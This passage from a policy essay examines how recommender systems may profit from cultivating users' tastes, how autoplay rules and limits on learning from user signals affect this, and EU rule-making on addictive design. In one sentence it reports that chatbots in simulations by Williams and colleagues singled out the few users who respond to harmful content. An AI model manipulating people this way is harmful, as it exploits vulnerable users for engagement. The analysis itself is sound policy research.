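Rules on features such as autoplay can also make cultivating a taste less profitable, even though they don't mention tastes. In the earlier example, Nadia watched whatever the recommender showed her, and cultivating her taste for chess was profitable if the discount factor exceeded 0.74. If she switches autoplay off and then starts every cookery video but only half the chess streams, the recommender earns nothing from the streams she skips, and her taste for chess grows more slowly. The threshold then rises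 to about 0.99. If she skipped more than about 56% of the chess streams, cultivation would never be profitable.

This overstates the effect, because someone who came to love chess would stop skipping it. The effect also depends on Nadia turning autoplay off. For people who leave it on, cultivation is as profitable as before.

Limits on what the recommender may learn are more direct. Without signals from individual users, it can't identify the few who respond to a harmful kind of content, which the chatbots did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. It could still change tastes across a whole population by showing everyone the same popular material. A company that compares feed designs by total viewing time is also searching for an engaging policy, though more slowly and less precisely.

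Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace addictive designs to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. If they are right, lawmakers will have to keep adding features to the list. Sibony and colleagues welcome giving the Commission the power to update the digital rules without a new law, which would speed this up. But the Commission would need evidence about each new feature, and the company that invented it would usually have that evidence first.
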